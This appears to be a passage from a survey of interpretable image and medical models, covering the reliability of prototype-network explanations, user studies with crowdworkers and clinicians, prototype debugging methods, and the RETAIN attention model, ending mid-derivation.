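With the CaiT backbone, the network lost only 1.5 points. In one explanation, the strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet was the similarity between its eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes paired black wings with black car doors, or orange feathers with orange paint.

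Thinking of prototypes as landmarks helps explain the accuracy. Distances to enough landmarks fix a position on a map, whatever the landmarks are. Similarities to 2,000 prototypes may likewise locate a photograph in the latent space well enough for the final layer to identify the species, even if the prototypes have nothing to do with birds. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes represent what their pictures suggest.

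The experiment doesn't show that normally trained networks make such strange matches. Ordinary projection uses patches from the prototype's own species, and anyone would notice a car in an explanation of a bird. The substitution also cannot work on PIP-Net, which stores no prototype vectors. Baniecki and Biecek worry more about how viewers explain the matches to themselves. Someone who sees a wing matched to a car door can quickly come up with a reason, such as the color black. People probably do the same when both pictures show birds, and then they have no reason to doubt their guess.

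### Low scores for parts that look the same

JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding detail, which leaves faint traces in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed all the training photographs of those species, at a quality setting of 20%, but left the other photographs unchanged. Real datasets can have this flaw if the images come from different sources, for example if one hospital compresses its scans and another doesn't.

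The researchers then scored each prototype on test photographs of the species whose images they had compressed, both with and without compression. The two versions of each photograph look almost identical to people, but the scores dropped sharply without compression. The highest-scoring prototypes also changed, so the explanation did too.

The drop in accuracy without compression shows how much the networks relied on it. ResNet-18 was 80.2% accurate when the test photographs had the same compression as the training photographs, and 44.8% accurate when none were compressed. Photographs of the 100 uncompressed species are identical in both tests, so the whole loss must come from the other half, where accuracy fell by about 71 points. The same calculation gives a drop of 72 points for ResNet-34 and 63 for VGG-19.

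The network had learned to use compression as a clue to the species. This may have improved its accuracy, since an ordinary ResNet-18 ProtoPNet reached only 75.8% and compression traces narrow 200 species down to 100. The explanation doesn't show this. It only places one bird's head beside another, so a viewer may assume that the heads matter. The JPEG experiment is more worrying than the one with calculated noise, because a hospital could make this mistake without anyone trying to fool the network.

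Hoffmann and colleagues largely fixed the problem by compressing each training image with a probability of one half, whatever its species. Scores became steadier, though not completely stable, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by at most 1.9 points compared with normal training. However, someone has to suspect compression before applying this fix. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful, but they urge caution, especially in medical imaging, where people are much worse at spotting a nonsensical match than they are with birds.

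ProtoPNet's training sometimes separates parts that look alike. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prototype for the wing of a chipping sparrow. The field sparrow has almost the same wing, but training penalizes the network for matching that wing to the prototype. Huang and colleagues replaced the final layer with one in which each species' score depends only on its own prototypes. With ResNet-34, each prototype then had an average of 8.5 similar prototypes in other species, up from 3.9.

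They blame the original layer's negative weights between a prototype and other species. That cannot be the whole cause, because the fixed negative weights only increase the differences between the species' logits. The new layer also averages the scores instead of adding them and learns the weights of that average, and either change could matter. Some disagreement with casual human judgment is also unavoidable, because a network that separates look-alike sparrows has to respond to small differences, as an expert birdwatcher does.

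### Which feature drives a match

Before Hoffmann and colleagues published their experiments, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues had proposed a partial solution in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020). They kept ProtoPNet unchanged and added a measure of how much each match depends on hue, texture, shape, contrast and saturation.

The method makes five altered copies of a photograph. One has shifted hues, one has less contrast and one has less saturation. A noise filter smooths away fine texture in the fourth, and a wave-like warp distorts shapes in the fifth. Nauta and colleagues tuned the changes so that each moves the photographs' latent vectors by the same average distance, which makes the five results comparable. The importance of feature $i$ for prototype $j$ in photograph $k$ is the drop in the similarity score at the original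 position of the match:

$$\phi_{i,j,k} = g_{j,k} - \hat{g}_{i,j,k}$$

Here $g_{j,k}$ is the score on the original photograph and $\hat{g}_{i,j,k}$ the score on the altered copy.

One of their prototypes shows red, webbed feet. As an invented example, suppose it scores 4.0 on a test photograph, 2.5 after the hue shift and 3.8 after the warp. These drops give hue an importance of 1.5 and shape 0.2, so the network is responding to the red color and hardly at all to the webbing.

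To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average over all training photographs and give more weight to those with high similarity scores:

$$\phi_{i,j} = \frac{\sum_k \phi_{i,j,k}\, g_{j,k}}{\sum_k g_{j,k}}$$

The weights reduce the influence of photographs that don't show the relevant part. If the feet are hidden in a second photograph, the prototype might score 0.5 on it, with a hue importance of 0.1. A plain average of the two importances would be 0.8, while the weighted average is about 1.34.

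In the real network, hue was the most important feature of the feet prototype, and shape mattered little. Photographs of other species that matched the prototype strongly supported this reading. Another prototype appears to show a red eye, but hue had little importance, and its best matches in other species had dark and light stripes around the eye. A green patch from a spotted catbird matched a bird of a different color because of the patch's dotted texture. Four white pelican prototypes look much alike to people but depended on different features, including texture for one and hue for two others.

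These results show that a picture alone can suggest the wrong feature, and that a simple test can correct the mistake. The evidence for the method itself is weaker. Nauta and colleagues have no record of the true features to check its results against, and they show only selected examples. They also use a statistical test to argue that a prototype's importance scores are the same on training and test photographs, but the very small p-values they report would normally indicate a difference. The five features are also not fully separate, because smoothing texture can blur shapes.

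The method also tests only the features on its list. Adding JPEG compression as a sixth change would probably have exposed the shortcut in Hoffmann and colleagues' networks, but only someone who already suspected compression would have thought to add it. Like the improved heat maps, the method is a post-hoc explanation of one part of a network that was meant to explain itself.

### Whether a prototype keeps to one body part

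Huang and colleagues wanted a measure that needs neither selected pictures nor human judges, so they used the 15 body parts marked in the bird dataset to test whether a prototype matches the same part across photographs.

For each test photograph of the prototype's species, they draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the strongest match and list the marked parts inside it. For every part, they compute how often the box contains it. According to their supplement, they leave out photographs in which the part is hidden. If $a_j$ is the list of the 15 resulting shares for prototype $j$, the consistency score of a network with $M$ prototypes is

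$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\max(a_j) \ge 0.8\}$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the crown of the head is visible in 28 photographs of clay-colored sparrows, and a prototype's box contains it in 24 of them. The share is 0.86, which is above the 0.8 threshold, so the prototype counts as consistent. If the box contained the crown in only 20 of the 28 photographs, the share would be 0.71, and the prototype would fail unless another part reached 0.8.

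The stability score measures what happens when random noise $\xi$ is added to each photograph $x$. If $o_j(x)$ is the list of parts in the box and $I_j$ the set of test photographs for the prototype's species, then

$$S_{\text{sta}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x \in I_j} \mathbb{1}\{o_j(x) = o_j(x+\xi)\}$$

These are the results on birds with a ResNet-34 backbone:

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
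|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

Across five backbones, ProtoPNet's consistency never exceeded 31.6%, so more than two thirds of its prototypes did not reliably mark any one body part. When Huang and colleagues replaced the random noise with noise calculated to move the match, ProtoPNet's stability fell from 53.8% to 26.2%, and their own network's stability fell from 72.1% to 60.8%. Their network has the new final layer and an added training term that encourages the backbone's last layer to keep the spatial layout of an early layer.

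More accurate networks generally had higher consistency and stability. Huang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. The comparison is weak support for this because the six networks differ in many ways, but they also found that within ProtoPNet, species with more consistent prototypes had higher accuracy.

Other researchers now use both scores. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024), for instance, reports a consistency score 9.4 points above those of earlier networks with ResNet-34. But the scores depend heavily on details of design and training, so comparisons are safest within a single study. With ResNet-34, Huang and colleagues raised ProtoPNet's consistency from 15.1% to 52.9% just by changing the similarity function and some settings, and adding a penalty that pushes a species' prototypes toward right angles with each other. They had not yet added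 the new final layer or the new training term.

A high consistency score also doesn't confirm that a person has correctly guessed what a prototype means. The box is positioned by upsampling, so it can mark the wrong part of the image. Even if the box is accurate, a prototype that always lands on the head counts as consistent when it is responding to compression traces there. A low score is still useful because it can show that a prototype has no stable meaning.

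### Twenty-two metrics for three networks

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) report the widest set of automatic tests so far. Their software library, QuanProto, contains 22 metrics, 13 of them new to prototype networks. They used it to test ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, all with ResNet-50 backbones, on images of birds, images of cars and two collections of animal photographs. Several metrics need images with marked body parts or outlines, so their results cover only the birds.

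One group of metrics measures how far matches move and how much their scores change when the whole photograph is slightly altered. The researchers made small changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, together with slight noise, blur and light JPEG compression. PIP-Net's matches were the steadiest, which fits its training, since it is rewarded for giving two altered copies of a patch the same prototype. Its prototypes also matched clearly separate places in a photograph, whereas ProtoPNet's tended to match places close together.

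None of the three networks did well at keeping a prototype on one body part. PIP-Net did slightly better than the other two, but its prototypes also covered several parts across the test set. The high purity that PIP-Net's developers reported can be consistent with this result, because purity covers only each prototype's ten best matches, which are the most likely to agree. Schlinge and colleagues changed the consistency formula to an average without the 0.8 threshold, so their figures are not comparable with those of Huang and colleagues.

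The example pictures support the same conclusion. The researchers could often guess what a prototype stood for from a single photograph, but the guess tended to fail when they also looked at the matching training patch. On one of the animal datasets, they could hardly make out even an obvious concept such as a zebra's stripes.

Schlinge and colleagues conclude that these networks generally struggle to learn distinct, meaningful parts and rely more on simple properties such as color and shape. They rank PIP-Net as the most interpretable of the three. They infer the reliance on simple properties indirectly, largely from how close the vectors lie to one another and how much the scores change under small alterations. Unlike Nauta and colleagues, they did not measure color or shape separately.

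The training conditions are also a reason for some caution. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were 5 to 10 points less accurate on birds and cars than in the original papers, probably in part because the researchers halved the length of the prototype vectors. PIP-Net used a grid of 7 by 7 cells instead of its usual 28 by 28, so each patch covered an area 16 times as large. Better-trained versions might keep to single body parts more reliably. Schlinge and colleagues chose to test whether the models remain as interpretable as promised when training is imperfect, and ProtoPNet mostly did not.

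## What people can do with prototype explanations

Automatic scores can show that a prototype matches different body parts in different images, but not whether its explanations help people. Researchers have tested whether people can use explanations to decide when to accept a prediction, and to find and correct faults in the network.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In the largest study, *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) at Princeton University ran 19 experiments, each with 50 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The experiments compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that draw heat maps, GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM is a post-hoc method that highlights the regions behind an opaque network's prediction. BagNet is interpretable by design because it scores small regions of the image separately and adds up the scores. The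 researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one. Guessing would give 25% in the distinction task. These are the results on birds, where the last column covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly:

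| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Across all methods, including the heat maps tested on ImageNet, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Choosing among four options, they were right only about 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues see confirmation bias in these results, because people given an explanation tend to believe the prediction.

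ProtoPNet did comparatively well in the agreement task. Participants accepted its correct predictions 20 points more often than its wrong ones, compared with gaps of 5 points for GradCAM and 3 for ProtoTree. But they still accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions.

Participants saw simplified versions of the explanations. For each prediction, ProtoPNet produces ten prototypes with their source photographs, heat maps, similarity scores and weights. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues removed most of the technical detail and showed mainly the pairs of matching regions, which participants also rated for similarity. They simplified ProtoTree's explanations further, because its 511 tests and paths of up to ten steps had overwhelmed people in the pilots. Participants saw the network's decisions up to the last two tests, then made those two decisions themselves by judging whether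 each prototype was present in the photograph.

Two yes-or-no judgments lead to one of four species. If those judgments were independent, ProtoTree's 33.8% means that participants agreed with the network on each one only about 58% of the time. They could not reliably see a prototype where the network found one. The tree format was probably not the obstacle, since participants correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree.

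The similarity ratings also show this gap. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the participants' ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, almost no relationship. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues computed rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, where a negative number would indicate agreement, and neither was statistically significant. This evidence against ProtoPNet is weaker than it sounds, because the reported p-values suggest a comparison of only ten points, presumably the ten prototypes in order of rank. With ten points, only a correlation stronger than about 0.65 would be significant.

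Participants still valued explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate for identifying birds, 8.2 points for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 points for a self-driving car. Participants stated these preferences about imagined situations, after a task in which the explanations had helped them little.

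### Guessing what the network will answer

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several of HIVE's choices:

- Fine-grained ratings are unreliable when people do not share an understanding of what each point on the scale means.
- The rectangles around prototypes can include much more than the region that the network matched.
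- Participants saw the prototypes sorted by class and without their scores, although ProtoPNet compares the scores of all classes.
- The questions take for granted that each prototype makes sense by itself, and some show only background.

The first objection applies mainly to the agreement task and the similarity ratings, since people in the distinction task chose an answer instead of rating one. The missing scores are a more serious problem for the distinction task, because people without them cannot see how strong each match was, and that is part of ProtoPNet's reasoning.

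Davoodi and colleagues trained six prototype networks on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and related animals. They marked the strongest part of each heat map with an outline instead of a rectangle. Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, first had to pass a qualification test. In one experiment, people saw two prototypes from different networks and could accept either, both or neither as showing a relevant, identifying part of the subject. In another, they judged in the same way whether a prototype and its matching region showed the same concept. In the last, they saw the ten strongest matches for an image and guessed which class the network had chosen.

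| Network | Prototypes accepted | Matches judged similar | Network's decision guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

SPARROW is a variant of ProtoPNet with extra training terms that keep its prototypes distinct and narrow. For every network, people judged fewer than half of the matches similar, even though Davoodi and colleagues had picked the prototypes that mattered most to the prediction. Their result supports HIVE's finding, and they asked a simpler question and used better outlines than HIVE did. A clear prototype does not guarantee a clear match, since people accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but saw the resemblance in only 43% of its matches.

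The high scores in the last column come from a different task than HIVE's, so they don't necessarily contradict it. Participants saw a class number and a confidence level with each prototype. If seven of the ten matches carry the number 41, a participant can answer "41" without looking at the pictures. The experiment therefore shows that people understand how ProtoPNet adds up its evidence, but not whether they understand the evidence itself. ProtoPool did badly because its classes share prototypes, so each match carried three class numbers.

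The experiment also left out the hardest images. Davoodi and colleagues used only those for which the network gave the same answer when they kept just its ten strongest prototypes. On bird images, most of ProtoPNet's decisions passed this filter, but only 12% of ProtoPool's did. Even with 100 of ProtoPool's 202 prototypes, only 39% of its decisions stayed the same. A person shown ten of ProtoPool's matches therefore usually sees too little evidence to reproduce its answer.

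### Clinicians' accuracy and reliance

Clinicians know their subject and have reasons to question a prediction, unlike Mechanical Turk workers, who have no stake in a bird's species. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) report the largest benefit, in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity. Their network sorts 50-second EEG recordings from intensive care into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other" by comparing each one with prototype recordings from earlier patients.

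Eight medical workers, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, classified 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. They had the network's help in only one session, chosen at random. Average accuracy rose from 47% without help to 71% with it, and all eight improved. The average decision time also rose, from 25 seconds to 32.

None of the eight participants was an EEG expert, so they had a lot of room to improve. The screen also showed the predicted probabilities next to the prototype, so a participant could have improved by copying the most probable answer. The 24-point gain therefore measures the effect of the whole system, not of the "this EEG looks like that EEG" explanations alone.

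Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separated the effect of seeing a prediction from the effect of seeing the prototypes behind it. They adapted ProtoPNet to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The network chooses among 13 age ranges, mostly about two weeks wide. They also pruned it so that four prototypes account for 80% of its reasoning on average, compared with 42% before pruning. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age in 65 images, first alone, then with the network's prediction, and then with both the prediction and the matching prototypes.

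The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the network's prediction. Adding the explanation lowered it to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not statistically significant. The explanations always came last, so practice could account for some of it. The network alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by accepting its answer. The task was unfamiliar to them, however, since sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging age by eye.

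Individual results varied widely. With the explanations, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. One participant whose error grew by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

To measure reliance, Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice:

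$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2}{\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_m}$$

Here $\hat{y}_1$ is the clinician's first estimate, $\hat{y}_2$ the estimate after advice, and $\hat{y}_m$ the network's estimate. A clinician who first estimates 140 days, sees the network's estimate of 160, and settles on 153 has a weight of 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 with predictions alone and rose to 0.71 with explanations, again not a significant change.

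Relying heavily on the network is good only if the network is right. The researchers counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved toward a network estimate that was better than the clinician's own, or did not move toward one that was worse. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of decisions with predictions and 69.2% with explanations, a difference that could also be due to chance. Clinicians did not report more trust either, although they became slightly more confident in their own estimates.

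Prototypes can also make a wrong prediction more persuasive. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* with six radiologists and Proto-Caps, a network that classifies lung nodules as benign or malignant. The network scores features that radiologists use, such as roundness and margin sharpness, and shows a prototype for each feature.

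The radiologists judged 36 nodules. For 12 they saw only the prediction, for another 12 they also saw the feature scores, and for the last 12 they saw the prototypes as well. In each group, the network was wrong about half of the nodules. When it was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, the full explanation made them less accurate than the prediction alone, while the feature scores without prototypes made little difference. The radiologists also tended to be more confident in wrong predictions when they saw more of the explanation.

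The study was small, with only six wrong predictions in each group, and the nodules differed between groups. The radiologists also saw a single flat slice instead of the three-dimensional scan they normally examine, which Gallée and colleagues suspect made them easier to influence. But the pattern matches HIVE's, and it matters most for safety because an explanation should help a doctor catch the network's mistakes.

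Explanations that point to features of the image at hand may help doctors more than prototypes do. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations of this kind than with prototype-based ones. It also cites evidence that people defer less to wrong advice if the software makes them stop and review the case first.

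### Training on radiologists' markings

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't help with individual predictions. Someone who inspects all of a network's prototypes may find one that depends on the background or on a confounder, which is a feature that correlates with a class in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. They then need a way to correct the network.

IAIA-BL, a ProtoPNet from 2021 that classifies masses in mammograms, tries to prevent the fault during training. Radiologists mark the relevant region of a training image, and the marking becomes a mask $\mathbf{m}$ with a 1 for every relevant pixel and a 0 for every other. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, give the penalty that IAIA-BL adds to the training objective. For one image of class $y$, it is proportional to

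$$\sum_{\mathbf{p} \in \mathcal{P}^y} \|(1-\mathbf{m}) \odot \mathbf{A}_{\mathbf{p}}\| \;+\; \sum_{\mathbf{p} \notin \mathcal{P}^y} \|\mathbf{A}_{\mathbf{p}}\|$$

$\mathcal{P}^y$ is the set of prototypes of class $y$, $\mathbf{A}_{\mathbf{p}}$ is the activation map of prototype $\mathbf{p}$ enlarged to the size of the image, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first sum penalizes prototypes of the correct class for matching outside the marked region. The second penalizes prototypes of other classes for matching anywhere, much like ProtoPNet's separation cost.

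If a prototype of the correct class responds equally to the mass and to a label in the corner of the scan, the penalty applies only to the response to the label, so training moves the prototype toward the mass. But the penalty relies on the enlarged map, so it would miss any influence the label has on the grid cells over the mass.

Bontempelli and colleagues criticize the method as labor-intensive. A mask shows which pixels matter in only one image, so radiologists may have to mark many images before training improves.

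### Forbidding a prototype

ProtoPDebug, the method of Bontempelli and colleagues, asks for judgments about prototypes instead of pixels. They illustrate it with a bird dataset in which every training photograph of a crested auklet contains a blue square. The network learns a prototype for the square, so it fails on auklets without one and mistakes other birds with a blue square for auklets. The correction works as follows:

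1. For each prototype, the user sees the training images that activate it most strongly, with the matching region highlighted.
2. If the region shows a confounder, the user marks it. The program cuts out the box or boxes that hold 95% of the activation, runs the cut-out through the backbone, and stores the result in a list of forbidden concepts.
3. The user decides whether the ban applies to one class or to all of them. Snow might be a fair clue for "winter" but not for "wolf".
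4. The user can also mark especially good prototypes, which go into a list of concepts to keep.
5. The program trains the network further with two additional penalties, and the user inspects the new prototypes. The process ends when the user finds no more confounders.

For $v$ classes, the first penalty is

$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y} \max_{\mathbf{p} \in \mathcal{P}^y,\; \mathbf{f} \in \mathcal{F}_y} \text{sim}(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{f})$$

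where $\mathcal{F}_y$ contains the forbidden concepts of class $y$ and $\text{sim}$ is ProtoPNet's similarity score. For each class, it finds the prototype that is closest to a forbidden concept and pushes the two apart. The second penalty does the opposite for the concepts to keep, so that the network does not forget them.

Banning the blue square with one click can replace many masks, because the ban applies wherever the square appears. The ban also stays in force during later training, which makes the network less likely to learn the square again. The network can still relearn it, because the ban is only a penalty, which a lower classification error can outweigh.

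The method also depends on what the user can see. Users can easily spot a blue square, but not the JPEG compression that misled Hoffmann and colleagues' networks. A badly placed box can also lead users to ban a prototype that really depends on the bird.

### Choosing another model that is almost as good

ProtoPDebug has to retrain the network after every round of feedback. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Proto-RSet, which avoids this by keeping the backbone and the prototypes fixed and changing only the final layer. Many different sets of final-layer weights give almost the same error on the training data, and Proto-RSet searches them for one that meets the user's requirements.

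Proto-RSet allows each prototype to support only its own class, which leaves one weight to choose per prototype. Let $\mathbf{w}^*$ be the weights with the lowest training loss $\ell$. For other weights $\mathbf{w}$, the program uses the approximation

$$\ell(\mathbf{w}) \approx \ell(\mathbf{w}^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)^\top H\,(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}^*)$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from the best weights, $\mathbf{w}^*$. All weights with a loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around $\mathbf{w}^*$. Removing prototype $j$ means keeping only the points of the ellipsoid where $w_j = 0$. These form a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can remove further prototypes in the same way. If no such points exist, the program reports that removing the prototype would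 raise the loss above the limit. The user can also set a minimum weight for a prototype.

An invented example with two prototypes shows why this is better than simple deletion. Suppose the best weight for each is 1, and changing the weights by $d_1$ and $d_2$ raises the loss by $0.1\,(d_1^2 + d_1 d_2 + d_2^2)$. The user accepts a rise of up to 0.08. Setting only the first weight to zero raises the loss by 0.1, which is too much. Also raising the second weight to 1.5 limits the rise to 0.075. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' bird networks, removing a prototype in this way roughly doubled the weight of another.

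They tested the method on a network with a fault that they had planted. In the training photographs of 100 bird species, they added a colored square, with a different color for each species. They then asked 31 people from the recruitment site Prolific to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, participants removed 81 prototypes and needed 34 minutes. The number varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 45, so they did not all make the same corrections. The researchers then applied other methods to the same removals:

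| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | −6.4 ± 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Retrain the final layer with a penalty | −0.6 ± 0.6 | 8.4 |
| ProtoPDebug | +0.8 ± 10.4 | 93.7 |
| Proto-RSet | −0.5 ± 0.7 | 2.1 |

The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations. ProtoPDebug has the best average, but its results varied so much that some users would have ended up with a far worse network. Retraining the final layer reduced accuracy by about the same small amount as Proto-RSet, but some of the prototypes that users had removed regained weight. Proto-RSet keeps those prototypes' weights at exactly zero, but its backbone was still trained on the squares, so the remaining prototypes could respond to the squares indirectly.

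Donnelly and colleagues also corrected a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or repeated another prototype. Removing nine of these raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet did not allow them to remove the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

They present the refusal as a useful warning, and it did prevent a large loss of accuracy. But the program measures a prototype's value on the training data, where a confounder can be very useful. If the tenth prototype really depends on something other than the lesion, the accuracy limit stops the user from removing the fault that most needs to be removed. Proto-RSet can add randomly chosen training patches as new prototypes and search again, which might turn up a legitimate replacement. Otherwise, the user has to choose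 between a less accurate network and one that relies on evidence a doctor would reject.

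## How RETAIN reads a patient's record

RETAIN (short for "reverse time attention") explains a predicted risk by dividing the score behind it among the codes in the patient's record. It uses only that record, whereas prototype networks explain a prediction by showing similar cases from the training data.

A standard recurrent network with attention doesn't allow this, because its attention weights apply to hidden states that already mix information from several visits. In RETAIN, Choi and colleagues instead represent each visit by a sum over its own codes, and use recurrent networks only to produce the weights that multiply these sums. The order of events can affect the prediction only through these weights.

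### Five steps from codes to risk

Take a patient with $i$ visits, and let $\mathbf{x}_j$ be the list of zeros and ones that records which kinds of code appear in visit $j$. The first step computes the visit's embedding:

$$\mathbf{v}_j = \mathbf{W}_{emb}\,\mathbf{x}_j$$

The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{emb}$ has one column for each kind of code, and in the heart-failure model each column holds 128 learned numbers. Multiplying the matrix by $\mathbf{x}_j$ adds up the columns of the codes that are present.

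The second step gives each visit a single weight, the visit-level attention $\alpha_j$. A recurrent network processes the embeddings from the latest visit to the earliest and produces a hidden state $\mathbf{g}_j$ for each one. A linear formula turns each state into a score $e_j$, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$\mathbf{g}_i, \dots, \mathbf{g}_1 = \text{RNN}_\alpha(\mathbf{v}_i, \dots, \mathbf{v}_1), \qquad e_j = \mathbf{w}_\alpha^\top \mathbf{g}_j + b_\alpha$$

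$$\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_i = \text{Softmax}(e_1, \dots, e_i)$$

In the third step, another recurrent network produces the variable-level attention $\boldsymbol{\beta}_j$:

$$\mathbf{h}_i, \dots, \mathbf{h}_1 = \text{RNN}_\beta(\mathbf{v}_i, \dots, \mathbf{v}_1), \qquad \boldsymbol{\beta}_j = \tanh(\mathbf{W}_\beta \mathbf{h}_j + \mathbf{b}_\beta)$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\beta}_j$ has 128 numbers, one for each coordinate of the visit's embedding. All codes in the visit share these numbers, so despite its name, $\boldsymbol{\beta}_j$ does not contain a separate weight for each code. The tanh function keeps each number between −1 and 1, so $\boldsymbol{\beta}_j$ can shrink a coordinate or reverse its sign.

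The fourth step applies both kinds of weight and adds up the visits. The symbol $\odot$ means that the model multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate:

$$\mathbf{c}_i = \alpha_1(\boldsymbol{\beta}_1 \odot \mathbf{v}_1) + \dots + \alpha_i(\boldsymbol{\beta}_i \odot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

The result, the context vector, summarizes the whole history in 128 numbers. In the last step, a linear layer turns it into a logit, and the sigmoid function turns the logit into a risk between 0 and 1:

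$$L = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{c}_i + b, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}}$$

This form predicts one disease. To predict several outcomes at once, Choi and colleagues give $\mathbf{W}$ a row for each outcome and use softmax instead of the sigmoid. Training adjusts the numbers in all five steps together to reduce the cross-entropy. The training records are labeled only with outcomes, not with which visits or codes should get a large weight.

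### Why the networks start with the latest visit

Choi and colleagues compare the reverse order to the way a doctor works back from the patient's present condition, and they give the technical reason for it in a footnote. RETAIN can make a prediction after every visit, computing new weights each time. If the recurrent networks ran forward in time, they would have processed only the first visit when they produced $e_1$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}_1$, so those values would be the same after 2 visits as after 50. A later heart attack could not change the $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ that applies to an early hypertension code. In reverse order, the hidden states for the first visit depend on all the later ones, so a new visit can change every earlier weight.

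Choi and colleagues also note in the footnote that recent visits often deserve more weight than old ones. Networks that read the visits in forward order would then have to give each new visit a higher score than the one before, which they consider computationally unstable for long records. For example, to double the weight at each visit, the score has to rise by about 0.69 each time, or about 37 points over the 54 visits of an average patient in their data.

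The formulas imply that the reverse order has its own limitation. The networks start with the latest visit, so they compute its $\boldsymbol{\beta}_i$ before processing any earlier visit. A chest-pain code in the latest visit therefore gets the same $\boldsymbol{\beta}_i$ whether or not an earlier visit recorded a heart attack. Earlier visits can change only the latest visit's $\alpha_i$, because softmax makes the $\alpha$ weights of all visits sum to 1.

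### Dividing the logit among the codes

The contribution score comes from writing the logit out in full. Substituting the context vector gives

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_j \mathbf{W}(\boldsymbol{\beta}_j \odot \mathbf{v}_j) + b$$

Each embedding $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the sum of its codes' columns. If $\mathbf{W}_{emb}[:,k]$ is the column for code $k$, and $x_{j,k}$ is 1 when visit $j$ contains that code, then

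$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \sum_{k} \alpha_j \mathbf{W}\big(\boldsymbol{\beta}_j \odot \mathbf{W}_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k} + b$$

Every term in the double sum belongs to one code in one visit. That term is the contribution score:

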